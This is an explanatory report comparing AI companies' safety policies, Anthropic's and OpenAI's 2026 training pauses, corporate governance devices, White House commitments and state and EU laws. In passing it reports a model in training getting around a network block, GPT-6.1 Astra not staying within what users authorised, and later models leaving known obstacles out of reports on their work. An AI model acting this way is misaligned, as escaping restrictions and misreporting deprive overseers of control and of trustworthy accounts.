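| Standard | Safeguards set for each level of ability | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, or safeguards that match those of careful rivals |
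| Main exception | From 2024, Anthropic could lower its requirements if a rival passed the threshold without similar safeguards | No duty when a close rival has weak safeguards |
| Who decides | Anthropic's management | Anthropic's management |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes Anthropic's original commitment as a pledge to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". A footnote made an exception for reckless rivals, which most summaries of the old pledge leave out.

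Next, the reader can apply both versions to the same case. Suppose Anthropic has a model that could replace its entire research staff, but its safeguards are six months behind.

| What rivals are doing | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None is close to such a model | Pause | Delay until the safeguards are ready or the lead is gone |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
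| One close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, or openly lower the requirements | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell how good their safeguards are | Pause | Probably no duty to delay |

The last row matters most in practice, because uncertainty used to favour pausing and now counts against it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to delay only if there is "clear evidence" that it is well ahead or "strong evidence" that all its close rivals are careful. If it had four close rivals, each with an independent 70% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four had them would be only 24%.

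A fair comparison must also include the duties that Version 3.0 added. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals create similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

Smaller revisions need the same attention. Anthropic has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The change log in the latest, version 3.4 (2026), lists some changes that tighten the policy and others that loosen it.

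- In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard to leave out protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that insiders added little to the risks in question.
- In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even when the policy doesn't require it to.
- Later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.
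- In July it stopped giving the full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised them to at least 200 employees instead.

The July version also changed the definition of a highly capable model. AI now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it has probably helped to double the pace of progress. It doesn't meet the second test if it greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. Anthropic explained that the threshold had proved hard to define. But the duty to delay depends on this definition, so changing the definition can change when the duty applies, even if the clause on delays stays the same.

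### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those results didn't prove that the risk was high either, and more powerful models had appeared before longer studies finished.

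Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act by the time models became this capable, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. It thought that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had described the highest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

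Its main argument is that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 2% if a careful developer keeps going, 5% if it pauses and careless rivals overtake it, and 1% if its pause persuades them to pause too. With these invented numbers, pausing reduces the risk only if it has more than a 75% chance of persuading the others. The old pledge will therefore seem more sensible to people who think that companies copy one another.

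Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that some observers now considered all AI companies' safety commitments worthless. He asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

The critics have a point, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals. A pledge to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, so dropping it because of competition removes most of its value. Semafor reported that one of the company's board members defended the change by arguing for flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But a company makes a binding pledge because it expects to want to break it later, which is the problem of time inconsistency.

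Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly and before the situation it feared had arisen, which counts in its favour. It could instead have kept the wording and decided each time that no model had quite reached the threshold.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had added an exception concerning rivals to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, ten months earlier. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

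OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. As The Decoder noted, OpenAI may do so only if the overall risk doesn't increase. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and noted that the new version also made testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

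The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still lets safeguards weaken step by step. Suppose safeguards can be scored from 0 to 10, two developers are at 8, and a third releases a risky model at 3. The first developer can drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. If the second has the same clause, it can drop to 4 too. Both would then be close to the level of the least careful company, without any of the three having broken its policy.

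The requirement to announce an adjustment is more useful to outsiders. If OpenAI ever uses the clause as written, it will issue a dated public statement. A company that quietly decides its existing safeguards are good enough leaves no such record.

### What the companies gave up in 2026

In 2026 both companies accepted costs that their written policies only partly explain.

| Action | Reason the company gave | What happened next |
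|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks | It restarted the large run on 28 August |
| September: OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | A model in training got around a network block | It resumed after 11 days, without live internet access |
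| September: OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't stay reliably within what users had authorised | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| November: Anthropic delays the first stage of training its next model | More time for safety work | The training is due to start in January 2027 |
| November: Anthropic pauses the general release of new frontier models | Safety measures must keep up with development | It announced the pause on 30 November |

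Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources into safety work in August. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20% more computing. The figure for the September stoppage comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report about OpenAI's own account.

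These decisions seem to have cost the companies money. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They complained that it was hard to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies applied similar standards. Anthropic's delay lasts six weeks. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said in an Associated Press story on the Los Angeles Times website that companies now measure the time between generations of models in weeks, so six weeks could be a large part of a generation.

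Commercial pressure remains. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work to users. According to the system card for the new models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. OpenAI therefore released the new models before it had fully solved a problem that had led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

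### Did the policies or the incidents cause the pauses?

The August pause is the best evidence that written policy mattered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Because the framework requires safeguards during the development of models at that level, OpenAI had to act before it had a product to release. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold.

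The other decisions fit the policies less well. OpenAI stopped training in September because a model had escaped its restrictions, which would have alarmed managers even without a framework. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The framework's main thresholds measure what a model can do, not whether it stays within its instructions.

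Anthropic's delays are even harder to attribute to its policy, because nothing in version 3.4 clearly required them. The company dropped its general duty to pause in February, then delayed a training run in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a proactive step that no particular danger had prompted, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

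A forecaster who read only the policies would therefore have expected Anthropic to be less cautious in 2026 than it was. But the year also had several public incidents, a federal investigation, an election and two planned stock market listings. Some critics thought the chief executives called for a slower pace to please investors and politicians. That doesn't explain every case, because Anthropic announced its latest delay after its listing, when bad news could still hurt the share price.

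If the companies are cautious because of incidents, their caution may fade as public attention does after other crises. A year without a scandal would be a better test of their procedures. If they still hold back models because of internal test results in late 2027, after such a year, those procedures are probably part of the reason.

Some of OpenAI's changes could last after the alarm fades. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new research systems without live internet access, and formal safety reviews before a model moves to the next stage. IT之家 reports that the company has also built a control room that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. A future chief executive could ignore these tools, but one who wants to pause will find it easier than it was in July.

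Outside evaluators may also help. In September Amodei promised to let them work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, and OpenAI then made a similar promise. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had started with four organisations, including METR. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

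Both companies now ask for common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes measures including speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, reports that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep some future models inside the laboratory permanently. Neither company has committed to doing this for its whole next generation of models.

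### Devices meant to bind successors

A company can also try to limit what its future leaders may do. The AI companies have used four main devices.

| Device | What it does | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Directors must weigh a public purpose against profit | Shareholders can vote to end it |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees without shares choose directors | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust |
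| Control by the OpenAI Foundation | A nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors | Most of its directors also sit on the company's board |
| Undertakings to state attorneys general | Public officials can object if the company breaks them | A later attorney general may not want to |

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Each company's directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. The law largely lets directors decide how to strike this balance, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. To sue an unlisted company's directors, they need at least 2% of the shares, but in a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's recent value of about $1.3 trillion, 2% would be worth $26 billion, so Anthropic's listing made such a lawsuit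 far easier to bring.

A company can also drop its public benefit status without telling the public. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. It did not announce the change, which CNBC reported more than a year later.

Anthropic set up its trust in 2023. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can elect a growing number of directors, up to a majority. But the policy requires Anthropic only to consult the trustees about changes, and Anthropic ended its pledge to pause while the trust was in place. The trustees may have agreed with that decision, so it doesn't show that they are powerless, but a trust can protect a commitment only if its trustees want to keep it.

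### How OpenAI's controls worked in 2023 and 2025

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. The board had no duty to investors and could dismiss the chief executive, so it looked like a stronger check than any of the safeguards above. On 17 November it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Many of the employees also stood to lose money if a planned sale of staff shares fell through. Within five days, the board agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

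The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but using it would have left the nonprofit in control of a company with almost no staff. The staff had a veto in practice, though they didn't appear in any description of OpenAI's governance. Someone judging a similar board power should therefore ask what staff and investors would do if the board used it.

The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous model. The directors hadn't fired Altman over a particular release, and they explained so little that even sympathetic employees had no reason to support them. A board that published the results of a failed safety test might get more support.

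Employees can also defend a commitment, as Google's did in 2018. But OpenAI fired three researchers in October 2026, and they complained that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to the Associated Press. The company replied that the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, the firings may make other employees slower to speak up.

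In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because they are responsible for protecting charitable assets. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's shares and the right to appoint and remove all its directors. OpenAI also made several promises to the attorneys general. When deciding safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not profit. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

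The outside officials had their own interests and powers, so they protected the nonprofit's control better than its board had protected itself in 2023. But investors gained too, because the restructuring removed the old cap on their profits. The commitments also depend on future attorneys general, whom voters elect in both states. A successor might have other priorities or welcome the company's jobs and tax revenue.

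It isn't yet clear how much influence the foundation's safety committee has. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI wrote that decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. This doesn't show whether the committee ordered any of the year's pauses. The best evidence of its influence would be a case where it stopped a release that management wanted.

### What happened in other industries

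Chemical companies have much longer experience with voluntary safety rules. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main association responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and public information.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used a federal register of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster. Measured against similar companies, members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership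 raised a plant's pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The likely reason is that the association had no real penalties in those years, so a company could benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work. Comparisons like these can't rule out that other differences between members and non-members explain the results. The early results also don't cover the period after the association began requiring independent certification.

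Each company writes and publishes its own frontier safety policy, so the policies differ and outsiders can see who promised what. But because they all go by the same name, a reader who hears that twelve companies have a policy may not realise that four of those policies set no conditions for halting development.

Company emissions targets are closer to these policies in form, because each company sets its own. In *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu tracked 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. About 9% missed their targets, and 31% stopped reporting on them before it was clear whether they had met them. About 60% met their targets, though the pandemic cut many companies' emissions that year.

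More than three times as many companies stopped reporting on their targets as visibly missed them. The researchers found no significant reaction to the failures from investors or the media, and no change in the companies' environmental ratings. The same companies had gained better press coverage and ratings when they announced the targets.

AI companies get much more scrutiny than a typical manufacturer with a carbon target, so a broken promise may hurt them more. They can still stay silent about a pledge, as OpenAI did about its computing pledge, but a permanent record of past goals makes such silence easier to spot. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and target date of goals the company has completed or significantly changed. One goal was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic reported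 that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, although it judged the result itself. The archive will be a better test of the company's candour when Anthropic has to record a goal it missed.

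## Comparing company promises to governments with state commitments

A company can drop a goal from its own website without having to explain why, but if it has made the same promise to a government, officials can at least ask what happened to it. The White House has collected two sets of safety promises from AI companies, one under President Biden in 2023, which researchers have had time to check, and one under President Trump in September 2026.

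### What companies did about their 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

The companies promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They agreed to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and can't do. Finally, they promised to study AI's risks to society and to use AI on problems such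 as cancer and climate change.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked whether each company had published evidence of meeting each one by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

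A zero meant that the researchers had found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to say little about how it guards its model weights, since the details might help a thief.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let k be the share of indicators a company has really met, and d the share of those for which it has published evidence. Its score is then

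k × d.

A score of 53% means that companies met 66% of the indicators if they published evidence for 80% of what they did, or 88% if they published evidence for only 60%. The 17% score on model weights is equally consistent with companies doing 68% of what they promised and disclosing a quarter of it, or doing 17% and disclosing all of it.

The scores could also be too generous. Companies earned points based on their own documents, which nobody had verified. They also earned points for things they would have done anyway. Google, for example, had paid outsiders for finding bugs in its software since 2010, so its credit for running such a scheme is little evidence that the promise had an effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, six months after making a commitment, what they did about each part of it and what they changed.

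The 53% average isn't really comparable with the record of American presidents' parties, which at least partly fulfil just over 60% of their election pledges. A government that keeps a promise usually leaves a law, a budget or an official notice that researchers can find, while a company may leave no record.

### The promises that nobody withdrew

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but left the company commitments in place, and Wang and colleagues point out that nobody ever undid them. The voluntary promises, now more than three years old, have formally outlasted the presidential order that built on them.

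That is less impressive than it sounds, because the officials who had obtained the promises were gone and their successors had no reason to ask about them. Even under Biden, the White House had not set up a way to monitor the companies. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

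It is unclear whether some of the promises have expired. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Congress never passed such obligations, but California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026 and covers some of the same issues. A company could argue that this law ended its promise to publish safety reports, and a critic could reply that one state's law doesn't count. No one in government checks the commitments, so neither side has to settle the question.

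The coverage of the promises has changed too, although the text hasn't. The first seven companies' July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The version that eight more companies signed in September covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The next model from a company far behind GPT-4 could therefore have fallen under the September terms but not the July ones. By now almost any new frontier model falls under both. A threshold tied to the best models of 2023 has become stricter as technology improved, whereas one based on computing power can become looser.

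### What the Seoul companies published

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a further set of promises, and four more joined later. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reports that they agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, and at release. They also agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to stop work on a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

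The Seoul companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. This is much easier to check than most of the 2023 promises, because an outsider only has to look for a document. By METR's count, only twelve of the twenty companies had published one by December 2025. All twenty also promised to stop development in an extreme case, and eight have policies that set conditions for doing so.

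Some of the other companies may have unpublished rules, and a company that builds no frontier models has little to write about. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in the 2023 commitments, which asked some companies to guard the weights of models they mostly didn't develop. Still, the companies that published no rules faced no visible penalty, and the Paris summit did not review these promises.

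### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, none of which creates a new regulatory requirement. CNA (2026) lists the dates that the companies and the administration set for these layers on 3 December.

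| Layer | Date | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models in training and use, against cyber, biological and chemical threats and against models breaking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Whether the company made an announcement, and what the standards require |
| An internal team that checks the controls | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company says who leads it |
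| An external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company names the auditor |
| An independent committee of the board | Meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Whether the company confirms the meeting |

The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, but the dates are still an improvement on the original text, which had none. An outsider could use them to answer five yes-or-no questions about each of six companies and draw up a small version of the 2023 scorecard in February. The new federal task force on AI is due to report at about the same time and could publish the answers itself.

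The accord has no penalties, even for a company that misses a deadline, and names no agency to supervise it, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also sets no standards for auditors and doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. When reporters asked how the administration would monitor the companies, the White House didn't directly answer, according to the Los Angeles Times.

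The rules for auditors matter because each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told the Los Angeles Times that such arrangements leave evaluators open to undue pressure. Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect auditors. The Accord has no such board, though Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that California enacted laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors.

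The government may be able to punish a broken promise under existing law. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that public commitments could let the FTC use its power over deceptive business practices. A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor would be a fairly clear case. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust". The president can now dismiss the FTC's members at will, so he would also have a large say in whether it brought a case against a company that had broken its promise, or against one that had only displeased him.

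Antitrust lawsuits could also disrupt the Accord. The six companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, but American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to skip the meetings, which would end part of the Accord even if no company decided to withdraw.

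### How the Accord compares with the 2023 text

Sanger (2026) writes that the Accord closely echoes Biden's agreement with many of the same companies. Five of the Accord's six signatories had signed the earlier agreement in 2023. But the commitments in the two texts are rather different.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft | 6, without those three |
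| Testing | Attacks on models by staff and outsiders, covering listed risks | Internal controls, with an outside check on whether they work |
| Model weights | Protection against theft and insiders | Not mentioned |
| Information for the public | Reports on abilities, limits and safety tests | None required |
| Information for government | Sharing of risks and dangerous abilities | None required |
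| Board of directors | Not mentioned | A committee that receives the auditors' reports |
| Future law | Promises last until regulation replaces them | Law might make sense "over time" |

Critics have mostly focused on what the Accord leaves out. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls it noncommittally worded and less detailed than the 2023 commitments. Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the 2023 commitments had specific guidelines for tests and reports.

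Both criticisms are fair, but the Accord improves on the earlier text in one respect. In 2023, companies made many promises but didn't assign anyone to check them. A company that follows the Accord will have an auditor and a group of directors who must read the auditor's report. According to Sanger, companies also committed to embedding outside experts who can raise the alarm. The signed text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is more modest. Under it, companies may use an "auditor or evaluator" for independent assessments, who need not be embedded in the company.

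The Accord may also change less than its long list of commitments suggests. Several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised independent evaluators (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). If both companies have auditors by January, little of the credit will belong to the Accord. Nvidia and xAI have said less about outside evaluation, so it would be better evidence of the Accord's effect if either company hired an auditor and published the terms.

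### Laws that hold a company to its own policy

Some governments hold companies to policies the companies write themselves. California passed the first American law of this kind, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

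The law's text, as reproduced in the legal database AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires such a company to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

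The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, and how it protects model weights. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outsiders' role in them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

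New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and borrows much from California's SB 53. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), the main differences are that companies will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules on reporting and publication. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

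Those fines were originally ten times higher. The act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. She signed an amendment reducing them in March 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A statute can therefore be substantially weakened before it takes effect, as Colorado's AI law also was.

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. An audit can reveal that a company has stopped following its policy even if the published text has not changed. But if the auditor measures the company against its own policy, the company can make the audit easier to pass by weakening that policy.

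The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies say. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by some other adequate means (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The code requires more specific content than the American laws do. For example, a company that follows it must define risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when its models might reach it.

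OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's whole code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break their duties under the AI Act up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What happens when a company weakens its policy

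Suppose a developer's policy says that outside experts will test every frontier model for six weeks before release. A new chief executive thinks this takes too long. He can rewrite the policy to say that the experts will test models "where appropriate", or he can leave it unchanged and give the experts three days.

| Law | He rewrites the policy | He keeps the text and gives testers three days |
|---|---|---|
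| California's SB 53 | Lawful, if the company publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Lawful, if the company publishes the new text | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois's audit requirement | The next audit may apply the weaker standard | An auditor may find it |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The company must explain the change to the Commission, and the Act's own duties still apply | Possible fine of up to 3% of revenue |

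California and New York let a company weaken its policy as much as it likes, as long as it does so openly. The openness requirement still helps anyone judging how long a policy will last. Without such a law, a company's promise can simply lapse, as OpenAI's computing pledge did. Under SB 53 a lapse is a violation, so a company that no longer wants to follow a rule has to publish a new version of its policy. Reporters can then compare the two versions and see when the policy changed and the reason the company gave.

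The law leaves some room for quiet changes. A company must publish its reasons only for a "material modification", and DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define that term, so the chief executive could call his new wording a clarification. A company may also black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security. A false statement about its compliance isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

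More seriously, SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer who knows that breaking a promise of "six weeks" could lead to a $1 million fine will suggest "sufficient time" instead. The law requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards, but it sets no minimum for either. A company can also divide its promises between a compliance document and a voluntary one. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Two months later it dropped its pledge to pause from the voluntary policy, and SB 53, which was already in force, didn't prevent the change.

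The American fines are too small to make much difference to the largest developers. The maximum for a single violation is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The EU's 3% fine would cost the same company $1.5 billion. A lawsuit by a state attorney general could also hurt a company by forcing it to produce internal documents or by worrying investors, and a company that repeats a violation with every model would face more than one fine. But a chief executive who compares only the fine with the revenue from releasing a model six weeks early has little reason to wait.

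California's law includes some protection against its definitions becoming outdated. From 2027, the state's technology department must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year and recommend updates to the legislature. The legislature can ignore the recommendations, but at least one office is responsible for noticing if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

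### When voluntary promises work better

Officials can collect voluntary promises quickly. The first seven companies made theirs in July 2023, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and developers of general-purpose models had no duties under it until August 2025. SB 53 was faster, but still took almost a year from introduction to taking effect. The leaders who signed the Accord had met for nearly two hours beforehand.

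Voluntary promises also let companies try out rules before they become compulsory. Nobody in 2023 knew what a frontier safety policy should contain, so a law passed then might have required the wrong tests. Several companies wrote their own policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels then used the idea. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that publishing these frameworks had become industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public, so they made publication mandatory.

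Company promises can also apply across borders more easily than laws. The Seoul signatories came from North America, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, and no legislature governs them all. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made similar promises at home in December 2024, pledging to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it didn't publish the results, so foreigners can't check them.

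The Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, makes a related argument for the Accord, that companies and auditors can adapt to new risks faster than a regulator can rewrite a rule. This is a good argument against a statute that lists specific tests, but not against one like SB 53, which leaves each company to write its own. National Law Review suggests that a legal duty to have effective controls and independent testing could stay useful for the same reason.

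### When they fail

A voluntary promise is weakest when keeping it would cost the company a lot and its rivals haven't made the same promise. Suppose each of the Accord's six signatories has an independent 10% chance of dropping out in a given year, and the others all leave once one does. The Accord then has a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of lasting the year. A company can't drop out of a statute, so a developer that wants to keep testing its models thoroughly has less reason to worry that a rival will skip the tests.

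The Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new frontier developer declined to sign the Accord. The Accord states that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, but it doesn't bind companies that don't sign, and the six signatories would then compete with a company that has lower costs. SB 53 would cover the new company once it passed the law's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

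A company's promise may also delay a law. Eastland describes the Accord as an attempt to avoid new government rules amid public concern, and cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Accord far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come.

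The events after the 2023 commitments support both sides. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger that officials knew pledges alone wouldn't be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an order. The promises came before binding rules and didn't replace them. But the Biden administration wanted those rules, while the Trump administration has spent two years trying to remove state rules. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Accord, too, will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. The FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the Accord's principles, could provide some if Congress passes it.

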